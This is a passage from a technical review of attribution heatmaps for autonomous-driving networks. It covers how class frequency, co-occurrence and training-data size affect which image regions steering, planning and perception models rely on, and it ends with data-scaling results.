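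The heatmaps also have a weaker connection to the driving output than Grad-CAM maps do. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn made them with EigenCAM, which finds the main pattern of variation in a layer's feature maps without using the gradient of the output. Such a map shows where the layer responds strongly, which can mislead, as *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many separate features, to study a model that scores possible paths. One feature responds to yellow road markings at left turns. In an example where the model chose to go straight, this feature had a negative attribution, so it counted against the chosen path. A strongly active feature may also have no effect on the choice.

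Mirzaie and Rosenhahn report that DTCP also attends more to moving road users and traffic lights than TCP does. Their images include a cyclist near a turning car and pedestrians breaking traffic rules, but these are selected examples.

Object size also affects the scores of methods that hide parts of the image. *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues at Nagoya University, 2024) compared heatmaps that score pixels with heatmaps that score whole objects. The team fine-tuned three convolutional networks on BDD-3AA, a set of 500 two-frame video clips. The networks classify whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right, and do not output a steering angle.

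The object-level method masks the bounding box of a vehicle, lane, pedestrian or traffic light and scores the object by how much the predictions change. To compare it with three pixel-level methods, Zhang and colleagues masked the highest-scoring parts of each image, up to 60% of its area, and measured how similar the predictions stayed to the originals. The table gives the area under the similarity curve, where lower is better. Dividing by 60 gives roughly the average similarity, so 30.94 is about 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

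| Network | Object-level | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.94 | 32.01 | 41.10 | 44.27 |
| LRCN-50 | 40.01 | 42.18 | 47.30 | 46.37 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.41 | 38.97 | 38.64 | 39.37 |

The object-level maps did best in all three networks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these maps have an advantage in this test, because both the method and the test work by masking. Grad-CAM was the best pixel-level method for one network and the worst for another, so results that depend on it alone, such as Chalom's profiles, may vary with the architecture. Five licensed drivers rated how convincing the maps were on a scale of 1 to 5. The object-level maps averaged 3.5 to 4.2, and the others averaged 2.7 to 3.4.

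Masking a larger area tends to change the output more. Zhang and colleagues think this may help make the object-level maps convincing, because large objects are usually close and therefore important. But it would cause errors in a comparison of classes. At the same distance, the back of a car covers about three times the area of a person, so masking vehicles could change the output more than masking pedestrians, even in a network that treated both alike. The Nagoya results are not broken down by class. A study comparing cars and pedestrians would need to use masks of similar size.

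### Shadows, reflections and false traffic lights

A network can also respond to a class through pixels that do not belong to it. *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (2018) gives an example from a perception model that predicts whether there is a hazard or a red light, while separate software drives the car. In one frame, a pedestrian's shadow is visible at the bottom left, but the pedestrian is not. The Grad-CAM map for "hazard stop" concentrates on that region. A ground-truth segmentation map would label the shadow as road or pavement, so the attribution there would not be counted towards the pedestrian class, even though the shadow is evidence of a pedestrian.

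The paper also argues that such maps would be much harder to interpret for a network trained to imitate a driver. A single throttle output has to respond to speed limits, red lights, cars and pedestrians, so its heatmap mixes them all.

Shi and colleagues found a similar problem with traffic lights. They trained DenseNet, a convolutional network that classifies actions like the Nagoya networks, on BDD-OIA, a set of about 20,000 scenes labelled with four possible actions: forward, brake, turn left and turn right. Their semantic attribution method, which traces a decision back to named ellipses, is a variant of integrated gradients. It starts by changing the pixels with the lowest combination of gradient and semantic score, rather than changing all pixels at the same rate. This is meant to reduce attribution to irrelevant areas.

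In one example, the road, the left kerb and the car in front contributed most to the decision. In another, the model braked because of cars in three directions. In a third, a green reflection on a building contributed to a decision to drive forward. Shi and colleagues suspected that the model had mistaken the reflection for a traffic light, so they drew red circles in the front view of the validation images. The heatmaps marked the circles, the method identified them as traffic lights, and 27.6% of the decisions were wrong.

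This is an intervention test, which gives stronger evidence than the heatmaps alone. Measuring how much the circles contributed would require comparing the 27.6% with the error rate on the unaltered images and repeating the test with circles of another colour. The reflection also shows that a class total can be misleading in the other direction, since a segmentation map would label the reflection as "building".

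Shi and colleagues also calculated attribution totals from segmentation labels, but used them to compare attribution methods. They found the classes that most methods ranked highest in a frame and measured how much of the output score was attributed to them. They settled on two classes because the result with one depended on whether a method could locate something as small as a traffic light, while three could cover almost the whole image, as car, road and sky did in one frame. Sky was probably selected in that frame because of its size.

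A model can also respond correctly to a pedestrian when its heatmap doesn't show why. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) compares two versions of CIL++, a transformer-based driving model for CARLA, one of which was also trained to focus its attention on chosen classes. Both versions braked for an approaching pedestrian, but the unguided version's attention maps did not make the reason clear. An analyst who relied on those maps could have concluded that the model neglected pedestrians, even though it had braked for one.

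### Transformer-based models in 2026

*NEAT* (2021) includes an early attempt to check a driving model's built-in attention against segmentation maps. The model predicts what is present at points on an overhead map of the scene. For one random point in each validation scene, the researchers took the 32 × 32 pixel patch with the highest attention weight and checked its ground-truth labels for the predicted class. The patch contained that class in 79.67% of scenes. This is encouraging, but a common class will often appear in a patch by chance, and the figure combines all classes.

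The newest comparisons cover larger models. *TuringPAI*, from the Chinese car maker XPeng, describes two planners that combine a convolutional first stage with a transformer, trained on about 298,000 hours of the company's own recordings. XPeng's engineers calculated integrated gradients for the planned path across seven camera views. The paper shows two main scenes, a left turn by day and another at night. The daytime maps highlight other road users, including a pedestrian. The night maps highlight the traffic signal and the rear wheel or tail lights of the vehicle ahead. Sky, buildings and vegetation tended to produce weaker responses in the version that compresses the image more, although this varied between camera views.

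XPeng's engineers call the analysis qualitative, and they did not calculate totals by class. The night scene is especially hard to interpret, because dark areas score low against a black baseline regardless of what the model has learned. A weak response to a bright daytime sky would be more informative.

Yang and colleagues report more systematic results for planners, but they summarise how concentrated attribution is within and across six cameras and do not break it down by object class.

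The most detailed class results come from an intervention test of Alpamayo 1, a model that processes images and language and outputs a planned path. In *What Do They See?* (2026), Panda, Maia and colleagues used an image generator to remove one object at a time from 210 nuScenes scenes and fill the gap with plausible background, producing 3,062 pairs of images. They blanked out every camera except the front one and measured how far each removal moved the average planned path.

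Removing a car caused the largest change in 78 scenes (37.1%), a person in 48 (22.9%) and a traffic light in 41 (19.5%). These figures partly reflect how many of each object the scenes contain. Cars ranked first 1.6 times as often as people, and nuImages has about 1.5 cars for every pedestrian, so a single person may have been about as influential as a single car. This estimate is rough because Panda and colleagues chose the frame with the most objects in each scene, and the ratio in those frames could be different.

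Buses ranked first in 19.1% of their appearances and trucks in 16.4%, while the average for all objects was about 7% (210 of 2,975). Traffic lights were close to that average at 7.7% (41 of 531), although they are small. Size explains much of the advantage of buses and trucks. Top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for second-ranked objects. Replacing a large object also changes more of the image, so some of the effect could come from the editing.

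The rankings were unstable when Panda and colleagues ran the model with three random seeds, and only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there. They conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. Random variation in the planned paths could produce the same instability, and inpainting empty background would show how large that variation is.

The most influential objects were not always useful to the model. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. For 49.3% of objects, removal brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's.

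### Road, vehicles, pedestrians and sky compared

A dash in the table means there is no separate result for that class. None of these studies controlled how often each class appeared in the training data.

| Study | Model and data | Method | Road and markings | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Sky | Class frequency controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalom | Six steering networks; data not named in the abstract | Grad-CAM with segmentation maps | – | – | – | – | Not stated |
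| Khan and colleagues | Steering network; CARLA | Grad-CAM samples; removing and merging labels | Largest effect when removed | Marked in samples | Merged into "other" without loss | – | No |
| Bojarski and colleagues | PilotNet (steering); real roads | VisualBackProp; shifting regions | Markings and edges marked | Marked | – | – | No |
| Mirzaie and Rosenhahn | DTCP (steering and speed); CARLA | EigenCAM overlap | Road 0.30–0.41; road lines 0.01–0.02 | More attention than baseline | Marked in examples | – | No |
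| Zhang and colleagues | Three action classifiers; BDD-3AA | Masking objects; three pixel-level methods | – | – | – | – | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Action classifier; BDD-OIA | Semantic attribution | High in an example | High in examples | – | High total in one frame | No |
| *TuringPAI* | Path planners; XPeng recordings | Integrated gradients (qualitative) | – | Marked | Marked in an example | Tends to be weak | No |
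| Panda and colleagues | Path planner; tested on nuScenes | Removing objects | – | Cars first in 37% of scenes | First in 23% of scenes | – | No |

The evidence of influence on steering is strongest for road markings and edges. They appear in the heatmaps of several steering networks, and removing them from the input harms performance the most, even though they cover few pixels. Sky is one of the largest classes, but the only sign that it has a strong influence is a high total score across its pixels, which its area could explain. Pixel share therefore seems to be a poor guide to what these networks use. How closely a class varies with the steering fits these results better, since road edges shift across the image when the road bends, while the sky looks much the same.

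Merging pedestrians into "other" made no difference to a network that could only steer, but removing a person often changed the path of a planner that also set the speed. The difference in tasks may explain these seemingly conflicting results. The models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so comparing them can't show whether the number of pedestrians in the training data matters.

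## Does unequal representation change what a network relies on?

Researchers can isolate the effect of class imbalance only by changing the make-up of the training data, or each class's weight in the loss, while keeping everything else the same. Several teams have done this with perception models and with classifiers outside driving. These changes affected what the networks relied on, but didn't always make them rely more on the most common class.

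### Common classes in a segmentation network

A segmentation network's loss has one term for every pixel, so a common class contributes more terms. During training, each pixel pushes the score of its true class up and the scores of all other classes down. Let $s$ be the pixel share of pedestrians, and suppose that an untrained network gives every pixel the same probability $q$ of being a pedestrian. Differentiating the loss with respect to the pedestrian score gives these average pushes:

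$$\text{up} = s(1-q), \qquad \text{down} = (1-s)\,q .$$

With ten classes, $q$ starts at about 0.1. If pedestrians cover 0.5% of the pixels, the upward push is 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045 and the downward push is 0.995 × 0.1 = 0.0995, which is 22 times as strong. Training therefore begins by lowering the pedestrian score everywhere. The two pushes balance when $q$ reaches 0.5%, the pedestrians' share of the pixels.

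This dominance fades as the network learns the common classes. Each pixel pushes up the score of its correct class by 1 minus the probability the network already gives that class. Suppose road covers 35% of the image and pedestrians cover 0.5%, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 99% on road pixels but only 30% on pedestrian pixels. The road pixels then contribute 0.35 × 0.01 = 0.0035 and the pedestrian pixels contribute 0.005 × 0.7 = 0.0035, so the two contributions are equal even though road covers 70 times the area.

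The calculation covers only the output scores. The effect on earlier layers also depends on the features the classes share. Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* that previous work on classifiers found that majority classes dominate the gradients in those layers too.

### Rare encounters in a steering network

A steering network's loss has one term per frame, and a class matters only as far as it helps to predict the command. Suppose that pedestrians change the correct command in 2% of frames. A network that takes them into account has a squared error of 0.01 in every frame, while one that ignores them has an error of 0.04 in the frames where they matter. The second network's average error is

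$$0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.04 = 0.0106 .$$

The error quadruples in the frames with a relevant pedestrian, but the average rises by only 6%, from 0.0100 to 0.0106. More generally, if a class matters in a fraction $f$ of frames, ignoring it raises the average loss by

$$\Delta L = f\,(e_{\text{ignore}} - e_{\text{use}}),$$

where $e_{\text{ignore}}$ and $e_{\text{use}}$ are the errors in those frames without and with the class. Pixel share does not appear in this formula. A lane-edge feature that lowers the error by just 0.0006 in every frame is worth as much to the loss as responding correctly to every pedestrian. If pedestrians changed the steering in only 250 of 100,000 frames, as in the earlier example, ignoring them would raise the average by less than 0.0001.

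An engineer who picks the network version with the lowest average loss could easily overlook such a difference and choose one that does not respond to pedestrians.

Training still gives the network some correction for the error, because the 2% of frames now supply 7.5% of the loss. But a network can lower its training loss by memorising particular encounters, which doesn't help with new ones. Dablain and colleagues saw this in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects. They kept 5,000 training images of the largest class and 50 of the smallest. The network correctly classified 96% of the smallest class's training images but 62% of its test images. For the largest class, the figures were 98% and 94%. A steering network that has seen only a few dozen swerves around pedestrians could have the same problem.

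### Frequency, co-occurrence and information

A class's frequency, its co-occurrence with particular commands, and its informativeness can all affect what a steering network learns. Informativeness is how much the class improves the prediction once the network has used everything else in the image. For instance, people waiting at a junction may co-occur with turning, but they add almost nothing to the prediction if the junction itself is visible.

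| What the camera sees | Frequency | Co-occurrence with a steering command | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road edge on a bend | High | High | Yes |
| Person at the edge of the lane | Low | High, if drivers steer around them | Yes |
| Person waiting at a junction | Moderate | Some, by coincidence | Hardly |
| Sky | High | Depends on when and where the car recorded | No |

Sky is the clearest example of a class that is frequent but uninformative. It can still become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the target in the training recordings but has no real connection with the task.

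Suppose half of a dataset comes from a motorway under cloud, where the steering targets average zero. The other half comes from an anticlockwise circuit in sunshine, where they average −0.004, the value for a left-hand curve with a radius of 250 metres. A network with no other evidence would output the overall average, −0.002, for every frame. If it used the colour of the sky, it could output 0 under cloud and −0.004 in sunshine, which would lower the squared error by 0.000004 per frame. Outputting zero on a curve of that radius gives a squared error of 0.000016, only four times that reduction.

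If a network is trained on two routes recorded in different weather, and the sunny route bends mostly left, blue sky helps it predict steering. Clear road edges would make most of that help redundant, because they predict each bend directly. Where the markings are faint, though, the network might steer slightly left whenever the sky is blue. Reducing the sky's share of the pixels wouldn't solve this, since a thin strip of blue identifies the sunny route as well as a large area does. Recording both routes in both kinds of weather would remove the shortcut without changing the number of sky pixels. Cropping out the sky, as in PilotNet's input, removes this cue, but sunshine also changes the colour and shadows of the road.

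### Training sets with one dominant road user

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Classes*, Katare, Solans Noguero and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of class frequency on models trained to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in nuScenes driving images. At first, one class made up 67% of the examples in each training subset and the other two shared the rest equally. The researchers then adjusted the proportions step by step until all three classes were equal.

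The heatmaps suggest that a model can attribute features of one class to a similar, dominant class. In a vision transformer trained mostly on motorcyclists, the attention maps for "motorcyclist" also covered parts of a cyclist. Katare and colleagues conclude that the model had failed to learn the cyclist's own features. But the model still mixed up features of different road users when trained on equal numbers of each class, so class imbalance can't be the whole explanation. The paper shows only sample images and doesn't total the attribution by class, so the size of any shift is unknown.

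Accuracy differed greatly between the classes. The table shows how much the predictions of ResNet18, a convolutional network, overlap with the correct labels (IoU, in percent).

| Conditions | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Motorcyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1 | 53.6 | 76.4 |
| Night | 78.5 | 8.3 | 40.7 |
| Bad weather | 67.3 | 7.5 | 18.9 |

Pedestrians are the most common of the three classes in nuScenes and had the highest scores. Cyclists and motorcyclists have almost the same number of labels (17,060 and 16,779), but cyclists scored 23 points lower in normal conditions, so frequency can't explain that gap. Bicycles have thin frames, and the label probably includes many parked ones, which may make the class harder to learn. SqueezeNet, a smaller convolutional network, had nearly the same pattern, with average precision of 86.3 for pedestrians, 54.7 for cyclists and 77.8 for motorcyclists.

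The results also don't show how a class's score changed as its share fell from 67% to a third, the comparison that would isolate the effect of frequency. Another table in the paper gives ResNet18 scores of 75.3 for pedestrians and 68.4 for cyclists, a far smaller gap, and the paper doesn't explain why the gaps differ.

Katare and colleagues also measured selectivity, which compares a neuron's average response to one class with its response to others. ResNet18 scored 0.80 for pedestrians, 0.67 for cyclists and 0.72 for motorcyclists. The measure comes from earlier work on neural networks, and the group had applied it to driving data before. Katare, Kourtellis and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Detection and Generalization in AI Algorithms on Edge for Autonomous Driving*, calculated it as

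$$S = \frac{\bar{x}_c - \bar{x}_{\text{other}}}{\bar{x}_c + \bar{x}_{\text{other}}},$$

where $\bar{x}_c$ is the neuron's average activity for class $c$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{other}}$ its average for the remaining classes. A score of 1 means that the neuron responds to one class only, and 0 means that it responds to all classes equally. The 2024 paper uses a slightly different denominator. Either way, selectivity describes what a neuron responds to, and the network's output may hardly depend on that neuron.

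### When the common class leaves an almost empty heatmap

A network may find little evidence in an image for the class it saw most often in training. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, by Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024) of the University of Zurich, reports this result for faces rather than driving. The study examined a convolutional network that answers 40 yes-or-no questions about portraits, such as whether a person is bald. Only 2.3% of the training faces are bald, so "not bald" is by far the majority answer.

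For each question, the Zurich team marked the region of the face where the evidence should be and calculated the fraction of the Grad-CAM total inside it. When the network answered "no", they negated the gradients so that the heatmap showed the evidence for "no". They used the same images and architecture to compare an ordinary network with one whose training loss gave both answers equal weight.

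| Question and answer | Share of training images | Attribution in the expected region, ordinary loss | Attribution in the expected region, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald: yes | 2.3% | 74.4% | 68.7% |
| Bald: no | 97.7% | 0.1% | 43.1% |
| Eyeglasses: yes | 6.5% | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Eyeglasses: no | 93.5% | 0.1% | 57.1% |
| Young: yes | 77.9% | 33.0% | 73.4% |
| Young: no | 22.1% | 96.2% | 90.0% |

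The imbalance must have caused much of the gap, because the weighted loss sharply raised the majority answers' scores. The results for "young" also count against the explanation that "no" answers have less to highlight (baldness has a location, but its absence doesn't). For "young", the majority answer is "yes", and the "yes" heatmaps are the ones that miss the expected region.

The ordinary network was still very accurate on the majority, wrongly labeling only 0.5% of non-bald faces as bald, but it missed 19% of the bald ones. When it answered "not bald", the heatmaps were often blank or highlighted the corners of the picture.

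The arithmetic of the loss explains how this can happen. The network's final score is a weighted sum of image features plus a constant called the bias:

$$z = \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\boldsymbol{\varphi} + b .$$

The training targets were +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", with a squared-error loss. A network that ignored the image would do best by always outputting the average target, 0.023 − 0.977 = −0.954. Its squared error would be 0.002 for a face that isn't bald and 3.8 for a bald one. Because this constant output fits the majority almost perfectly, the network needs image features mainly to recognise bald faces. Zhang and colleagues think the corners serve as a second constant, because they contain nothing relevant and can be active regardless of the face.

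Grad-CAM can show less attribution for situations that are more common in the training data. Frequent examples determine the network's default output, which it can produce without evidence from the image. Grad-CAM measures how image features change the output, so it doesn't show the contribution of the network's bias terms.

Grad-CAM exaggerates the effect. Its averaging step and ReLU can produce blank heatmaps, which Zhang and colleagues scored as zero. HiResCAM, which does not average gradients, put 14.1% of the attribution for "not bald" in the expected region, compared with 78.4% for "bald". That gap is still large, but smaller than the one under Grad-CAM, where the figures were 0.1% and 74.4%. The study also used only one architecture.

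Similarly, Dablain and colleagues found that the two strongest of the 64 final features in their CIFAR-10 classifier were enough to predict over 90% of the training images in the four smallest classes, while the largest classes needed more. The largest single contribution to the class score averaged 8.3 in the smallest classes and 2.6 in the larger ones. So a rare class can depend on a few very strong features, and the network fails on new examples that lack them.

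The imbalance also affected the layers that extract those features. When Dablain and colleagues retrained only the final layer on the full balanced dataset, accuracy rose from 73% to about 79%. A network trained on balanced data from the start reached 93%.

In steering, the equivalent of the face classifier's common answer is driving straight, because "bald" and "not bald" are outputs, while pedestrians and sky are part of a steering network's input. The face study suggests that heatmaps for straight driving could highlight a featureless region, such as the sky, that serves as a constant. High attribution on sky would then be unrelated to its share of the pixels. The effect is probably weaker in steering networks, which have to make small corrections even on a straight road.

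### Changing what a class appears with

Some experiments have varied co-occurrence instead of frequency. Pfau and colleagues did this with the skin-lesion classifiers and ink marks described earlier. In their original training data, ink appeared in 48% of images of moles but 76% of images of actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun-damaged skin. They built a second training set with ink in 66% of the images of each diagnosis, and a third with ink in every image. They also repeated images of rare diagnoses during training until all diagnoses were equally common, which largely rules out diagnosis frequency as an explanation.

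Equalising the ink rates reduced the variance in ink attribution between diagnoses from 0.007 to 0.003. Pfau and colleagues say that co-occurrence appears to drive the bias, but the reduction was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). More ink in a diagnosis's training images also did not lead to more attribution on ink. In the original network, attribution on ink was highest for melanoma and possibly for moles and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, although these three diagnoses had the lowest ink rates. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink may resemble dark skin pigment, but they have not yet tested this.

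An intervention test provides stronger evidence for the role of co-occurrence than the heatmaps do. Pfau and colleagues replaced everything except the ink with a uniform colour. The original network kept the same diagnosis for 52% of the images, so ink alone was often enough to reproduce it. The network trained with equal ink rates switched to the catch-all category "other" for 79% of images, a sensible answer when the lesion is missing. The two percentages measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure the improvement.

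Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence created a cleaner test for segmentation networks. In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, they first remove everything around an object and then search for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the network's confidence in the object's class. Let $R$ mark the object's pixels and $M$ the surroundings to restore. If $x_M$ is the image with only the object and those surroundings visible, the search finds

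$$M^* = \arg\min_M \; \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 + \frac{\big\lVert R \circ \max\big(f_c(x) - f_c(x_M),\, 0\big) \big\rVert_1}{\lVert R \rVert_1},$$

where $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ at each pixel. The first term keeps the restored area small, and the second is the average loss of confidence inside the object.

To test grid saliency, the Bosch team made images of handwritten digits on textured backgrounds and paired one digit with one texture, which filled either the top or the bottom half of the background. The networks learned this pairing and segmented the digit less accurately in test images without it, especially if the texture had never appeared with any other digit during training. Grid saliency put more than 90% of the context attribution on the half with the paired texture, but plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third gradient method did about as well as guessing.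 A network can therefore depend on a co-occurring background that common attribution methods fail to locate.

Hoyer and colleagues then applied grid saliency to a perception model for Cityscapes. The table shows how much context attribution fell on bicycles and buildings when the model labelled people correctly and when it confused riders with pedestrians.

| True class | Predicted class | Attribution on bicycles | Attribution on buildings |
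|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% |

For riders, the team also compared the attribution with the classes present in a band around each rider. Road, vegetation and buildings received less attribution than their presence there would predict, and bicycles received more. The model relied most on bicycles, which distinguish a rider from a pedestrian, even though the other classes are much more common.

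The errors are consistent with the same explanation, but they don't prove that bicycles caused them. Pedestrians whom the model mistook for riders may simply have stood closer to bicycles. Removing the bicycle from the image and checking whether the label changes would show whether the bicycle caused the error.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues ran this kind of test on everyday photographs in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. When they erased a dog from a picture, an object detector no longer found the frisbee beside it. They also switched off features inside the detector that represented an object's surroundings. Switching off "person" features affected surfboard detection more than switching off "surfboard" features affected person detection.

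Dreyer and colleagues attribute the difference to co-occurrence in the training data, where 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Such lopsided figures are a direct result of class imbalance. If $N_A$ images contain class A and $N_B$ contain class B, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(B \mid A)} = \frac{N_A}{N_B},$$

because both probabilities count the same shared images. If the two percentages refer to images, about 19 times as many images contain people as contain surfboards. A rare class can thus be an excellent predictor of a common one while the common class is a poor predictor of the rare one. The detector still depended more on people when it looked for surfboards, probably because it had seen hardly any surfboards without a person.

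The same could happen to rare pedestrians. According to the Delft paper, nuScenes has 149,921 labels for adult pedestrians and 1,934 for children. If 80% of the children stood beside an adult, each with a different one, only about 1% of the adults would stand beside a child. The training data would then contain few children alone. A perception model could learn to rely on the adult to recognise a child, and miss a child who has no adult nearby.

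### A controlled experiment on steering

None of these experiments varied the share of a class in the training data of a steering network. An experiment that did so would have to change frequency and co-occurrence separately. With a simulator, researchers could create four datasets of 100,000 frames each:

| Dataset | Frames with a pedestrian | Frames in which the driver steers around one | Rate |
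|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| B | 5,000 | 2,500 | 50% |
| C | 50,000 | 250 | 0.5% |
| D | 50,000 | 2,500 | 5% |

Datasets A and B differ only in how often pedestrians coincide with a steering change. C adds 45,000 frames to A in which pedestrians are visible but irrelevant to the steering. If a larger pixel share is enough to increase attribution, pedestrians should receive more of it in networks trained on C than in networks trained on A. If co-occurrence matters more, they should receive less, because pedestrians affect the steering less often in C. D has the same co-occurrence rate as A but ten times as many examples, so comparing the two tests whether the amount of data matters when the rate is constant.

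All four datasets should have the same routes, weather and steering angles. In A and C, the driver would steer around a barrier in another 2,250 frames to replace the missing manoeuvres around pedestrians. A fifth dataset in which pedestrians never affect the steering would show how much attribution they receive just because of their outlines and position. Each dataset would need several networks with different random starting weights.

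Researchers should then test all the networks on the same images, including pairs that differ only in the presence of a pedestrian. They would measure the relative attribution of each class, the change in steering within each pair, and the error in frames where the driver steers around someone. The average error alone could hide a difference between the networks. *Analyzing the Effects of Handling Data Imbalance on Learned Features* (Khakzar, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for chest X-rays, changing how the loss weighted rare findings barely affected two standard measures of accuracy. But the heatmaps covered more of the areas that radiologists had marked as diseased, and often more of the surrounding image.

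The same simulator could test whether sky becomes a shortcut. One training set would pair blue and grey skies with roads at random, and the other would have blue skies mostly on left-hand bends, with the same number of sky pixels in both. The researchers would then change only the colour of the sky in the test images. If the steering changes in networks trained on the second set but not in those trained on the first, the co-occurrence of blue skies and left-hand bends has created the shortcut.

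## How many samples of each class are needed?

The simulator experiment outlined above compares 250 and 2,500 frames in which the driver steers around a pedestrian. Whether either number is enough depends on whether the frames are for training a network to respond to pedestrians or for measuring how much attribution a trained network gives them. A small pilot study and basic statistics can be used to calculate the number needed for measurement. For training, there seems to be no published figure for any object class in a steering network, so the evidence has to come from path planners, perception models and classifiers outside driving.

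### What counts as a sample

Pixels are a poor unit for counting samples, because the thousands of pixels covering a nearby pedestrian all show the same person at the same moment. Counting objects is better, although in video the same person appears in many frames. The survey *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018) reports that the Caltech pedestrian dataset contains only about 1,300 different people. CityPersons, which adds pedestrian boxes to Cityscapes images, has fewer labelled instances but about 19,000 different people.

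Some labelled pedestrians are also too small or too hidden to be useful. *CityPersons* (2017) trained its pedestrian detectors only on people at least 50 pixels tall and no more than 35% hidden. A person 50 pixels tall in a nuScenes image would be only about 6 pixels tall at PilotNet's resolution.

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) treat a 10-second clip of 20 frames as one sample in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. For a steering network, the best unit to count is probably the independent encounter, meaning one pedestrian in one place who changes what a competent driver would do. Recording that encounter at 30 frames per second instead of 2 produces 15 times as many frames but no additional encounters.

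### The learning curve

A learning curve shows how a network's test error falls as the number of training samples $n$ grows. Many published curves are close to a power law:

$$\text{error}(n) = \varepsilon_\infty + a\,n^{-b}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, $a$ sets the scale, and the exponent $b$ determines how fast the rest of the error shrinks. Halving the error above $\varepsilon_\infty$ takes $2^{1/b}$ times as much data, or about ten times as much when $b = 0.3$. A network trained on 500 encounters with pedestrians would then need about 5,000 to halve that error and about 50,000 to halve it again.

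| Exponent $b$ | Data needed to halve the error above $\varepsilon_\infty$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.35 | 7 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times |
| 0.07 | 20,000 times |

Simple statistical models typically give exponents of 0.5 or 1, as Hutter (2021) notes in *Learning Curve Theory*. Real networks usually improve more slowly. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35 for translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image classification. Better architectures lowered the error at every size but did not make the curves steeper. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) cites exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 from another study, and describes the power law as only a good candidate, partly because researchers have seldom tested it against alternatives.

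To apply the formula to an object class, a researcher should count encounters with that class and measure the error only in frames where the class matters. Averaging over all frames would hide most of the improvement.

### Predicting the requirement from a small subset

Collecting data is expensive, so engineers want to estimate how much they need in advance. Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, tested such estimates with image classifiers and with perception models for BDD100K and nuScenes. They trained a network on increasingly large subsets of a small dataset, each containing the last, fitted a curve to the scores, and calculated the dataset size at which the curve would reach a target score.

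Small errors in the fitted learning curve caused large errors in the estimated number of images needed. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, a classifier needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to data from up to 600,000 images were off by 1 to 6 percentage points of accuracy at 900,000 images, but the resulting estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. A learning curve is almost flat at large sizes, so a slight shift up or down greatly changes the number of images at which it reaches the target.

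As remedies, Lucas and colleagues suggest collecting the data in several rounds, refitting the curve after each, and aiming slightly above the real target. The table shows simulated results for a segmentation network on BDD100K, starting from 10% of the images and using a power law. Each figure is the amount of data collected divided by the amount needed, for whichever target gave the lowest ratio.

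| Maximum rounds of collection | Aiming at the target | Aiming above the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.48 |

With a single round of data collection, engineers could end up with half the images they needed, or with well over twice as many. Lucas and colleagues recommend planning for up to five rounds. They saw the same trends when the target was the score for one class in nuScenes. However, their main simulations drew images at random, so all classes grew in roughly the same proportion. They leave collecting extra images of a weak class to future work.

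### What driving studies have found

The scaling study closest to PilotNet is *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA paper that Bojarski co-wrote. It covers an end-to-end driving model trained on 16 to 8,192 hours of recordings. A convolutional network, ResNet-18, processes the front camera image. The rest of the model combines the result with the car's motion and an instruction such as "turn", and outputs a path for the next three seconds. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions after three seconds.

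Increasing the data from 16 to 8,192 hours, a factor of 512, reduced the error by about 42%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000, and 5% about 273,000. According to their fitted curve, even unlimited data would improve the result by about 6.6%.

These predictions depend heavily on the shape of the curve. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes the same results as roughly log-linear, which would mean every doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount. The last doubling reduced it from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. If that continued, a 5% improvement would take about 22,000 more hours instead of 273,000.

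Naumann and colleagues also fitted separate curves for three kinds of driving. The hours below are each kind's share of the largest dataset, and the reductions come from the fitted curves.

| Action | Share of data | Hours in the largest set | Error at 8,192 hours | Reduction since 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 7,520 | 0.88 m | 42% |
| Turning | 5.2% | 426 | 1.73 m | 41% |
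| Lane changing | 3.0% | 246 | 1.54 m | 30% |

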